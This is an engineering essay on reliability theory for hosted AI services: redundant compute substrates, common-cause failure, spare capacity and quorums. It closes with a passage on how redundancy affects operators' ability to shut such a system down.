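# How many independent compute substrates a hosted AI system needs

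## What a hosted AI system runs on

A hosted AI system is a model that runs on servers in data centres and that users reach over the internet. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic), Gemini (from Google) and Grok (from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) all work this way. The user's phone or laptop sends and displays text, but nearly all the computation happens in the data centre on accelerators, chips built for the large matrix multiplications inside a neural network. If those chips lose power, or if one of the services between them and the user fails, the user loses access to the system.

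A service's availability is the share of time in which it answers requests correctly. A service with 99 per cent availability fails for about 88 hours a year, one with 99.9 per cent for just under nine hours, and one with 99.99 per cent for about 53 minutes. Engineers usually raise availability by running the system in more than one place. A compute substrate is a set of computing facilities (machines, power, network and the software that manages them) that can run an AI system without relying on any other such set. Two halls of accelerators that depend on the same login database count as one substrate, because a failure of that database can stop both.

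### The path of a request

Suppose an accounting program sends a model a question about an invoice. The program looks up the service's internet address and usually gets the address of an edge network. This is a group of servers in many cities, often owned by a separate company, that decrypt traffic, block attacks and pass the rest on. An identity service then checks the sender's password or secret key, and whether the account has usage allowance left.

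The request then enters the serving system. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe the one they work on at Microsoft in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. An API gateway receives the request. A load balancer chooses machines by checking their health and comparing their free capacity. It also groups requests into batches and caps the number of tokens (the word fragments that models take in and produce). An inference engine then computes the answer from the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

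The engine rarely runs on a single chip. Anthropic's models are too large for one and are split across tens of chips or more, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's account of faults in August and September 2025. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need thirteen chips. One failed chip can therefore stop a whole copy of the model. The engine stores intermediate results in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute the entire conversation for every new token. The tokens return to the user along the same path the request took.

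Everything on this path belongs to the data plane, which does the work users ask for. The control plane starts, configures and directs the machines. In the system that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, it holds the model settings, traffic routing, load-balancing policies and engine deployment parameters. The two planes can fail separately. If the control plane is down, engines that are already running may keep answering, but operators may be unable to start new ones or redirect traffic. Failover (moving work from a failed substrate to a working one) often requires them to do both.

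### What a second substrate needs

The weights are easy to duplicate because they stay fixed between releases, and a terabyte crosses a ten-gigabit link in under 15 minutes. But each copy has to be protected from theft, and found if somebody later wants the model deleted. The serving software is harder to duplicate when the chips differ. Anthropic runs Claude on three chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic has to validate any infrastructure change on all of them.

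The second site needs the certificates that prove its identity to browsers, the keys that decrypt stored data, and the credentials for every outside service it uses. These are easy to forget, and if the second site has to fetch them from the first when it starts, it can't start while the first is down.

User data (accounts, conversations, uploaded files) changes constantly. An operator can make every change wait until the second site confirms it, which slows the service, or copy with a delay and accept losing the last few seconds of changes if the first site fails. TechTarget's *The business case for a multi-cloud AI strategy* lists fees for taking data out and proprietary storage formats as further obstacles to moving data between cloud providers. It recommends containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so that at least the software can move.

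How much stored state a failover needs depends on the work. A single answer needs very little. If the request includes the whole conversation, any engine with the right weights can respond, and it only has to recompute the lost KV cache. The application resends the request, and the user notices a pause.

An agent is a model that works through a long task in a loop, using tools along the way. Its state includes the log of steps so far, the files it has edited, the permissions it holds and the outside actions it has already taken. If an agent pays a supplier and its site fails after the bank accepts the payment but before the log records it, a second site that picks up the log will find no payment and pay again. Extra copies of the weights don't prevent this. The standard remedy is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the bank can reject a duplicate, which works only if the bank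 supports it.

A site failure is also more likely to interrupt a long task than a short one. On a site that fails once per 1,000 hours on average, a failure interrupts about one in 360,000 ten-second answers and about one in 125 eight-hour agent tasks. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), likewise separates high-volume inference from always-on agents because their requirements for chips, software, networks, power and latency differ.

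### Failure domains, and what "independent" means

A failure domain is everything that one fault can stop at once. Cloud companies divide their facilities to limit what one fault can stop. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, and a region is a group of nearby zones. An AI service is also part of several larger failure domains.

| Failure domain | A fault that stops all of it | What lies outside it |
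|---|---|---|
| Server | A dead chip or power supply | Other servers in the same building |
| Availability zone | Fire, or loss of cooling | A zone with its own power and cooling |
| Region | A storm, or a fault in the region's control plane | A region elsewhere |
| Provider | A faulty update sent to every region, or the end of a contract | Another company's cloud |
| Chip family | A compiler or driver bug | Serving software for another make of chip |
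| Shared edge and identity services | A bad configuration at the edge, or a broken login database | A second way in, with its own login |
| Power grid | A blackout | Another grid, or generators on site |
| Country and legal authority | A court order, a sanction, a refused permit | Facilities and owners beyond that authority |

Each domain from server to provider sits inside the next. The other domains cut across these. The same chip family can be in use at every provider a company relies on, and one login service can control access to all of them.

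Most faults fall near the top of the table. About 96 per cent of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined affected a single endpoint. But their data cover severity levels 2 and 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the worst, so we can infer little from this figure about the rare faults that take out a region or a provider, which are the main reason for a second substrate.

Independence, then, is always relative to a named cause. Two substrates are independent of a cause if that cause, when it strikes one, leaves the other running. Two data centres in different states are independent of fire and may still depend on the same login service. (A cause that does stop both is a common-cause failure.)

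The Anthropic postmortem describes two faults that affected the routes to Claude differently. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a bad setting to the TPU servers behind its own interface, which put stray Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions. Bedrock and Vertex AI were unaffected. A separate routing error, which sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affected all three routes. At the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model; on Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. The three routes were therefore independent for the bad setting but not quite independent for the routing error, so the number of independent substrates Claude had that month depends on which cause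 of failure is meant.

### Where the large companies run their models

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required all training and inference to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Demand outgrew that arrangement, and in February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had "run out of GPUs", as its chief executive Sam Altman put it. Later that year it added Google's cloud for ChatGPT and its developer interface in the US, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. In August 2026 Friar named Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as partners, and presented Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip of its own.

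That list is longer than the list of hosts because several of the partners supply chips or energy. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's principal hosts in 2026 and treats its chips as predominantly Nvidia's. OpenAI can therefore turn to another host if it falls out with one cloud company, but it has far fewer alternatives if a flaw turns up in Nvidia's software.

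Anthropic has more variety in chips. Besides its existing capacity at Amazon and Google, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of Azure capacity and a $50 billion investment with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Its capacity is still somewhat concentrated by location. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used computing power equal to 1.19 million H100 chips, and that one Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000. If Anthropic was the campus's only user, as Epoch AI thinks likely, about 40 per cent of its capacity was at that site. Much of it would have gone to research and training, so losing the campus might not have cut service to users by as much.

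Power is another shared dependency. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, estimates that about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power will come from on-site gas generators. A site that can run on its own generators can keep operating during a blackout, but it depends on a gas supply.

In the most unusual arrangement, Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026. This data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX, which also owns Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. The site has over 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs of several generations (H100, H200 and GB200), and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal as a way to provide more capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic also has capacity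 at the newer Colossus 2 and pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company might at some point need the capacity back if compute became extremely scarce, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX let the site go because it ran into network delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 with two campuses more than ten miles away, and the mix of chip generations made the problem worse. Training one model across several sites requires the machines to stay synchronised, so distance slows it down. When serving a model, each site can hold complete copies and answer requests independently. Distance is then an advantage, because a fire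 or a local power cut is less likely to reach more than one site.

Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI kept Colossus 2 for its own models, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users. A business that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude may therefore depend on one site for both. SpaceXAI was already the most concentrated of the four companies. On Epoch AI's figures, the two Memphis campuses made up nearly nine-tenths of its capacity at the end of 2025. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion there, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes disputes over permits, so a regulator's decision could in principle cut off power.

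Google, like SpaceX, owns most of the chips that its own models run on. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, uses around half of the company's computing power, mostly on Google's own TPUs. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Cloud partners own almost all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. All four developers are American companies, so they share a single failure domain for some legal orders, however many buildings they use.

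A longer list of hosts does not always mean more substrates, either. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen growth at an annual rate of eighty times. Anthropic doubled its coding tool's five-hour usage limits on the day it announced the Colossus deal, and the new machines went straight to meeting demand. If four equal sites all run at full capacity and one burns down, the other three cannot take on its users, and a quarter of requests fail. Law can also limit which spare capacity is usable. Anthropic notes that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their data to stay in their own region, so an idle data centre on another continent may be no use to them.

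This raises two questions. The first is how many substrates a hosted AI system needs to stay up, which causes of failure they must not share, and how much spare capacity they need. The second is how the number of substrates affects the ability to stop the system, since each added host is one more company, and perhaps one more government, that has to act before the last copy stops running.

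## What reliability theory says about the number of substrates

Reliability theory is the branch of engineering that calculates how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. Under its simplest formula, two or three substrates appear to be plenty. The corrections to that formula matter more than the formula, and some of them give different numbers of substrates for different parts of the same AI service.

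### Independent failures

Call the share of time for which a substrate is out of action its unavailability, u. Suppose that any one working substrate can carry the whole service, and that a failure at one makes a failure at another no more likely. Two are then down at the same moment for a share u × u of the time, and n of them for

U(n) = uⁿ

If u = 0.005, an availability of 99.5 per cent, one substrate is down for about 44 hours a year, two are down together for about 13 minutes, and three for about 4 seconds. *Availability with redundancy*, an archived white paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses the same example to compare two spares with ten, which cost five times as much and save four seconds a year. AWS concludes that for almost any workload, having more than three spares brings no noticeable gain if each subsystem is up at least 99 per cent of the time.

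These figures are long-run averages, and most years have no joint outage. If each substrate fails about once a month for 3.65 hours (which gives u = 0.005), two fail together about once in eight years, for just under two hours, and three fail together about once in 1,100 years. The last figure isn't believable. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that substrates fail independently, and real ones don't. For the figure to hold, no fire, software bug, court order or mistyped command could affect all three sites in a thousand years, and hosted AI systems have existed for only a few.

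### Failures with a common cause

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe Fleming's beta-factor model as still the default way to allow for this in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and in this model a common cause always stops the whole group. The rest of the failures are independent. The unavailability of n substrates is then roughly

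U(n) ≈ βu + ((1 − β)u)ⁿ

The term βu doesn't depend on n, so extra substrates shrink only the other term and can't cut downtime by more than a factor of 1/β. If β is 0.1, a system with a hundred substrates would be down for a tenth as long as a system with one.

| β | Two substrates, downtime a year | Three substrates, downtime a year | Saved by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 4 seconds | 13 minutes |
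| 0.001 | 16 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 11 minutes |
| 0.3 | 13.2 hours | 13.1 hours | 6 minutes |

All rows use u = 0.005 and assume that shared failures last as long on average as other failures. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular AI provider.

A third substrate saves roughly the same few minutes in most rows, but the share of the remaining downtime it removes falls from more than four-fifths at β = 0.001 to 4 per cent at β = 0.1. When β is above roughly u, shared failures already cause most of the joint downtime of two substrates. An operator with two substrates who reduces β from 0.1 to 0.01, say by giving each site its own login service and release schedule, saves almost four hours a year, more than twenty times what a third substrate would save. Operators therefore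 need to measure β before debating n.

Lagos and Ávila give 1 to 10 per cent as the generic range of β for well-designed redundant equipment. In their own experiments, they call 5 per cent realistic, 20 per cent poorly separated and 50 per cent stressed. When failure data are lacking, engineers sometimes estimate β from a scorecard. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses one for control systems in nuclear plants. The scorecard grades eight features of a system from A to E, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The worst grades on all eight features give β = 0.3, and the best give 0.001. For two substrates, these values correspond to the bottom and second rows of the table.

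Evidence from large computer systems gives no reason to expect a negligible β. *Algorithms for Optimal Replica Placement Under Correlated Failure in Hierarchical Failure Domains* (Mills, Chandrasekaran and Mittal, 2017) quotes a one-year study of Google's cloud storage, which found that correlation among node failures "dwarfs all other contributions to unavailability". That study covered servers inside one company's systems. Failures should be less correlated across substrates at separate companies, but the study doesn't show how much less.

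### How far a shared cause reaches

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause stops every site, but many real shared causes stop only two sites out of three. The alpha-factor model, common in nuclear risk assessment, allows for such partial failures by using αₖ, the share of failure events that disable exactly k of the m components in a group. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report counts from the US nuclear regulator's database that add up to 405 common-cause failures for 1997 to 2020. Only 69 of these, or 17 per cent, were complete, meaning that the whole redundant group failed.

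The value of a third substrate depends heavily on how often a shared cause stops all three, which can't be worked out from pairs alone. Lagos and Ávila compare several models that give the same results for every pair of components. In the lethal-shock model, a shared cause stops every component. In the binomial model, it stops each component independently with some fixed probability. With 30 components and β = 5 per cent for every pair, the average number that fail in the first event is 1.05 under lethal shocks and 1.91 under binomial ones. With β = 50 per cent, the averages are 1.94 and 15.

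The same comparison for three substrates uses u = 0.005 and β = 0.1 for every pair. Both models give 4.6 hours of downtime a year for two substrates. Under lethal shocks, a tenth of each substrate's failures stop all three, and total downtime for three is 4.4 hours a year. Under binomial shocks, a shock that has stopped substrate A stops B with probability 0.1 and, independently, C with probability 0.1, so only one in a hundred of A's failures stops all three. Total downtime is then about 30 minutes a year, including cases in which one shock stops two substrates while the third is down for a different reason. The third substrate therefore saves 11 minutes a year under lethal shocks and about four hours under binomial shocks.

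An operator who has carefully measured β on two sites still can't tell whether a shared failure would always take down a third site or only sometimes. Knowing the cause of the failure helps. The failure of a login service in front of every substrate is a lethal shock. A bug in a driver that only some hosts have installed is closer to the binomial case, and a third host with different software then adds much more reliability than the beta-factor table suggests.

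### Spare capacity

In the cases so far, any one substrate can carry the whole load, which for an AI service means buying several times the accelerators needed at peak. It is cheaper to plan for losing only one substrate at peak load. If n equal substrates share the work, the remaining n − 1 must carry all of it, so each needs capacity for 1/(n − 1) of peak load. The total spare capacity is also 1/(n − 1) of peak.

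| Equal substrates | Spare capacity needed | Time a year with two or more down | Load still served when two are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 per cent | 13 minutes | None |
| Three | 50 per cent | 39 minutes | One half |
| Four | 33 per cent | 78 minutes | Two thirds |

(The times again assume independent failures and u = 0.005.)

In AWS's *Zonal services*, a workload that needs six servers runs nine, three in each of three zones, so that six remain if one zone fails. Microsoft's *Two zones or three*, a guide for Azure customers, also points out that three zones can need less total capacity than two. A company that needs 300,000 chips at peak, even after losing a site, must have 600,000 if it uses two sites, 450,000 with three and 400,000 with four. This reduction in spare capacity is an argument for more substrates that is separate from how rarely they all fail together, and it may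 be the strongest argument when chips are scarce. However, each added site brings its own staff, contracts and software to maintain, and the loss of a site happens twice as often with four sites as with two.

The rule assumes equal sites. If they are unequal, the spare capacity has to cover the loss of the largest. An operator with 40 per cent of its capacity at one site, as Anthropic probably had in Indiana at the end of 2025, needs spare capacity equal to 40/60, or 67 per cent, of its full load to keep serving that load if the site fails. It needs as much as an operator with two and a half equal sites would, however many small sites make up its other 60 per cent.

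The spare machines also have to be running before the failure. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* warns against plans that rely on starting new servers in the surviving zones, because they react only after the failure has begun. Such plans are even riskier for accelerators. OpenAI ran short of them in early 2025 even with every site working, and after the loss of a large site, many customers would be trying to rent the same few chips.

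An operator needs less spare capacity if it accepts reduced service after a loss. It has to choose which requests to drop, such as those from free users or overnight batch jobs. Chips that normally do research could also take over some of the load, but they count as spare capacity only if the research job can stop at short notice and the serving software is already on the machines.

### Sites that must agree

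Any working site with the right weights can answer a question. Changing a shared record is harder, because the sites have to agree on the change.

Suppose two sites, A and B, both hold a record that an invoice is unpaid, and the link between them breaks. If each site can act alone, agents at A and B may both pay the invoice. If each must wait for confirmation from the other, a failure at either site stops all payments, which makes the system less reliable than a single site. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a crash at B and a broken link look the same from A.

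Adding a third site, C, solves this if two of the three must agree before any site pays. If A and C can reach each other but B can reach neither, A and C carry on and B waits. When B reconnects, it needs a vote from A or C before it can pay, and both have a record that the invoice is paid because they took part in the earlier decision.

A quorum of q sites must agree. If up to f of the N sites may crash, the remaining sites must still be able to form a quorum, so q can be at most N − f. Any two quorums must also share at least one site, so 2q must be greater than N. Together, these conditions require N to be greater than 2f, so the system needs at least 2f + 1 sites, which is three to survive one crash and five to survive two.

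More sites are needed if a faulty site may send false messages instead of going silent. In the three-site example, if C is faulty, it can send A a vote to pay supplier X and send B a vote to pay supplier Y with the same money. A and B each count two votes, and both payments go through, because the only site the two quorums share is the faulty one. To prevent this, any two quorums must overlap in more than f sites, so 2q − N must be greater than f. Since q is at most N − f, as before, N must be greater than 3f, and the minimum is 3f + 1. With four sites and quorums of three, any two quorums share at least two sites. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one is working and will not vote for both payments.

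Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, object that engineers usually read these rules as guarantees, even though more than f sites can always fail in a protocol that survives f faults. They calculate that if each node has a 1 per cent chance of failure, three nodes that tolerate one crash work correctly with a probability of 99.97 per cent, and four nodes that tolerate one false sender do so with a probability of 99.94 per cent. Nine nodes that each have an 8 per cent chance of failure do as well as the three. These calculations treat failures as independent, but they acknowledge that real faults cluster, for example around software releases, and that modelling this is an open challenge.

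Quorums also change how much a third substrate helps. With u = 0.005 and independent failures, three sites that need a majority are down for 39 minutes a year, because any two failures stop the service. Two sites that can each answer alone are down for only 13 minutes. A service that needs a majority must have five sites to improve on those 13 minutes, and its downtime is then 39 seconds a year.

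False messages can come from faulty hardware as well as from attackers. Frank and colleagues mention processor cores that silently compute wrong results, at a rate of about 0.01 per cent at Google, compared with a 4 per cent annual failure rate for ordinary server faults. For records inside one company, that ratio favours the 2f + 1 rule, which requires fewer sites. The case for 3f + 1 is stronger when the sites have different owners who don't fully trust one another.

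Microsoft recommends choosing the number of zones separately for each component. Two can be enough for components that store no data, while those that depend on a quorum need a third failure domain or a witness, a small extra voter that breaks ties. An AI company could therefore run its models on two large sites and keep its account records and agent logs on three, with a few ordinary servers at the third site instead of another set of accelerators. Microsoft adds that having three replicas does not guarantee three failure domains. If two replicas share a zone, losing that zone leaves only one of the three, and the system stops.

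### Components in series

Redundant substrates are in parallel: one of them is enough. Components that a request must pass through one after another are in series, and the service works only when all of them do. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. For k shared components in front of n substrates,

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₖ × (1 − uⁿ)

Suppose every request passes through one edge network, one identity service and one account database, each with 99.9 per cent availability. Their combined availability is 99.7 per cent, which means about 26 hours of downtime a year. With a single substrate behind them, the total is about 70 hours, and a second substrate reduces it to 26.5. A third saves another 13 minutes, and further improvements behind the shared components make no visible difference. A second, independent identity service would save nearly nine hours.

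The beta-factor model describes the same situation using less information. A shared component that is down 0.05 per cent of the time adds 4.4 hours of downtime a year, which is the lower limit on downtime in the β = 0.1 row of the earlier table. An engineer can put known shared components into the series formula and use β to account for unknown ones.

### Dependencies that private contracts hide

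A customer may not be able to find out what its suppliers share. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) gives the example of an application that keeps its critical data with two storage providers, A and B. Each provider has several sites in different places, with separate network connections at every site, but both buy those connections from the same network company, C. The contracts are private, so the application's owner doesn't know this. If C has a disaster, makes an administrative mistake or gets into a commercial dispute with another network, the application loses both copies at once.

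Suppose each provider's own equipment is down 0.4 per cent of the time and the shared component C is down 0.1 per cent. A customer measures each provider for a few years, correctly finds 99.5 per cent availability for both, squares 0.005 and expects 13 minutes of joint downtime a year. The true figure is 8.9 hours, about forty times as much. The customer could detect the error only by comparing when the two providers fail, and C fails too rarely for a short trial to reveal it.

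Ford thought the problem would grow as companies began to resell and repackage one another's services, and he compared these arrangements to the financial derivatives whose hidden links contributed to the crash of 2008. He proposed mapping the dependencies in a graph with two kinds of node. An AND node works only if everything below it works, as in a series system, and an OR node works if anything below it works, as in a parallel system. Adding failure rates to the graph would give the true reliability of the combination. Since providers may not want to name their suppliers publicly, Ford suggested that they disclose them to a trusted third party, as manufacturers submit products to a safety laboratory. Researchers have since built tools that audit such dependencies.

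Ford called his paper speculative and offered informal arguments and anecdotes rather than measurements. The paper shows that hidden sharing can invalidate a calculation, but not how common such sharing is. AI hosting does have the structure he described. Claude and Grok may share a site, and customers who use Grok as a backup for Claude would learn this, if at all, from SpaceX's stock-market filing and outside researchers.

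He also described a link that a list of suppliers would not reveal. Once a minute, an application moves work away from its busier server. Its host adjusts processors at the same interval, speeding up busy ones and slowing down idle ones to save power. Each mechanism is stable alone, but together they overcorrect until all the traffic swings back and forth between the two servers, leaving half the capacity idle at any moment. Two AI hosts with a load balancer between them could in principle do the same.

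### Models of named causes

If the dependencies are known, they can be modelled one by one instead of being lumped into β. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (Bibartiu, Dürr and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a probability that depends on the nodes pointing to it. The nodes are data centres, racks, power supplies, switches and copies of the service. Each has its own chance of failing and a rule for how it fails when something it relies on does. For example, a server stops if its rack catches fire or if both its power supplies fail.

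Unlike simple multiplication of failure probabilities, this method lets evidence about one part change the probabilities for the others. In the example with the hidden network company, provider B is down 0.5 per cent of the time overall. When A is down, there is a one-in-five chance that C is the cause, so the probability that B is also down rises to about 20 per cent. A backup plan should use the 20 per cent figure, because B is needed as a backup only when A is down.

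Bibartiu and colleagues also include the network between the parts, so they count a running copy as down if nobody can reach it. A user of a redundant service needs to reach only one copy. If the service is replicated, meaning the copies keep common records, that copy must also reach enough others for a quorum, so failures in more switches and cables can stop the service. Their running example has seven copies of a database in two data centres and requires a majority of four. However the copies are divided, one data centre holds at least four, and losing it stops the database.

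The model has limits that matter for AI services. Its copies never move to another host, which rules out one common form of failover. Its components fail only by stopping, so it doesn't cover servers that return wrong answers. Its dependencies also can't form a loop, though they sometimes do in real systems, such as when a control plane runs on the same machines it is supposed to restart.

Placement algorithms take the number of copies as fixed and choose where to put them. For each possible event, such as a power failure in a rack, Mills, Chandrasekaran and Mittal count how many copies it would disable. They prefer the placement with the fewest events that would disable every copy, and break ties by the number of events that would disable all but one, then all but two, and so on. In their example, when three copies share a rack, two different events would each disable all three. When the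 copies are in separate racks, no event disables all three and one disables two. Copies in separate racks can still fail together if the racks share a switch. The method doesn't need failure probabilities, so it can be used when none are available, but it also gives a once-a-century flood the same weight as a weekly software release.

The algorithm of Mills and colleagues is fast when the failure domains form a tree, with each one wholly inside the next. The domains of an AI service don't all nest this way, since a chip family or a login service can span several providers. Mills, Chandrasekaran and Mittal (2015), in *Algorithms for Replica Placement in High-Availability Storage*, had already shown that the problem is NP-hard for general graphs, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But a laptop can check all 1,140 ways to choose three sites out of twenty, so an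 AI company will find it harder to draw the graph correctly than to choose the sites.

### What the formulas leave out

All the calculations above assume that work moves to a surviving substrate instantly and without fail. If the main site fails once a month and the switch to the backup takes five minutes, switching adds an hour of downtime a year, more than four times the 13 minutes for which two independent sites are down together. If the switch fails completely one time in twenty, that adds another 2.2 hours a year. Each of these losses is larger than any saving from a third substrate in the beta-factor table. An operator has to test its own failover to find out how well it works, because no formula can predict this.

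Theory can't supply β either. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often the failure is shared. Even the nuclear industry, which has recorded shared failures for decades, now has too few of them for a reliable estimate. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause failures in the database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

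A cloud engineer also cannot borrow the nuclear values. Ma and colleagues found that the starting estimates for strainers were two to three times higher than the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 per cent lower. If β differs that much between a strainer and a pump in the same plant, neither value is much help in estimating β for two data centres that share a login service.

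An AI company would need a long time to measure its own β. Suppose two substrates each fail once a month, and that in two years they never fail together. If β were 12 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no shared failure among each substrate's 24, so the record rules out only values above about 12 per cent. To show with the same confidence that β is below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 failures without a shared one. That would take 25 years at the same rate, and its chips, software and hosting contracts would all have to stay the same throughout.

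## What the same theory says about shutting down

The formulas for uptime count a running substrate as a success, but when somebody wants the system off, every substrate still running is a failure. Redundancy therefore makes the system harder to shut down.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) shows the reversal with two safety valves, one after the other on a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the pair is in parallel for that purpose. In normal operation both valves must stay open, and a fault that closes either one stops the flow, so the same pair is in series for avoiding false closures. In general, if any M of N parts can perform a function, N − M + 1 must fail before the function stops.

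A system that can run on any one of three substrates has M = 1 and N = 3, so a full stop has to take effect on all three. If a stop command works on each substrate with probability s, independently of the others, a full stop of n substrates fails with probability

F(n) = 1 − sⁿ

The table uses s = 0.99. A stop path is a complete route by which an order to stop reaches a substrate and takes effect. One path could be a command through the control plane, and a second might be a switch that disconnects the site's network.

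| Substrates | Full stop fails, one path each | Two independent paths each | Two paths each, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.11 per cent |
| Two | 2 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 0.22 per cent |
| Three | 3 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.32 per cent |
| Five | 4.9 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.54 per cent |

A second path therefore reduces the risk of an incomplete stop far more than extra substrates increase it. The last column applies the beta-factor model to the paths, assuming that a tenth of each path's failures also disable the other. An incomplete stop is then about ten times as likely as it would be if the paths failed independently. If both paths need the same login service, β may be much higher.

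Shared causes of failure make a full stop more likely to succeed. If the same faults blocked the stop on all three substrates, a full stop with one path for each substrate would fail in 1 per cent of cases, instead of 3 per cent with independent faults. An operator can also stop every substrate by switching off something they all need. For example, switching off the one login service in front of three sites shuts new users out of all three. Removing shared dependencies to improve uptime therefore also removes the operator's simplest ways to shut the system down.

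Services that need a quorum are easier to stop. If agents can make payments only when two of three sites agree, stopping any two sites stops all payments. With one shutdown path per site, the attempt to stop payments fails in about 0.03 per cent of cases. The third site may still answer questions.

The 0.99 is an assumption, but operators can influence the actual figure by testing. A stop path that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. If a path breaks once in 50 years on average and the operator tests it once a year, it is broken about 1 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.08 per cent, and a full stop of three substrates with one path each then fails in 0.25 per cent of cases, which is better than adding a second path at β = 0.1. But a realistic test stops a real substrate, and a company without spare capacity can't run one without turning users away.

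### Voting on whether to stop

A stop can also happen by mistake. Chemical plants guard against this by having several sensors or switches vote. With one-out-of-two voting, either device can trigger a shutdown. With two-out-of-two, both must agree, and with two-out-of-three, any two are enough. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper from the safety consultancy Kenexis, compares these arrangements.

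| Arrangement | Fails to stop when needed | False stops, relative to one device |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 3.3 per cent | 1 |
| One out of two | 0.14 per cent | 2 |
| Two out of two | 6.6 per cent | about 1/1,550 |
| Two out of three | 0.43 per cent | about 1/520 |

One-out-of-two voting prevents most failures to stop but doubles the false stops. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false stops, but a fault in either device blocks a necessary stop. Two-out-of-three voting does well on both counts but costs the most.

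The last two false-stop figures are too optimistic for real equipment because they leave out common causes, which Ye's formula includes. If 5 per cent of false signals come from a shared cause, two-out-of-three voting reduces false stops only to about a twentieth of the single-device rate. Ye also treats false stops as a safety problem, because operators who no longer trust a shutdown system may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error.

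In an AI company, the voters might be people. If a shutdown requires two executives to agree, one who is asleep can block it. Letting either executive order it alone avoids this problem, but then someone who steals one password can shut down the service everywhere.

The right rule also depends on how much of the system stops. A false stop of one substrate does little harm if the others have spare capacity, so an operator can let either of two alarms stop a single site. A false stop of every substrate is a common-cause failure. One four-hour stop every ten years averages 24 minutes a year, nearly twice as long as two independent substrates would be down together in the earlier example. A global stop could therefore require two votes out of three, after which either of two paths is enough to stop each substrate. Ye's worked example uses the same design, in which two of three pressure sensors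 must agree, and then either of two valves can stop the flow.

### Two shutdown systems in one reactor

All of Canada's operating nuclear power plants use the CANDU reactor design, which has two separate shutdown systems. *Nuclear power plant safety systems*, a public guide from the national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, explains that one system drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid. Both absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

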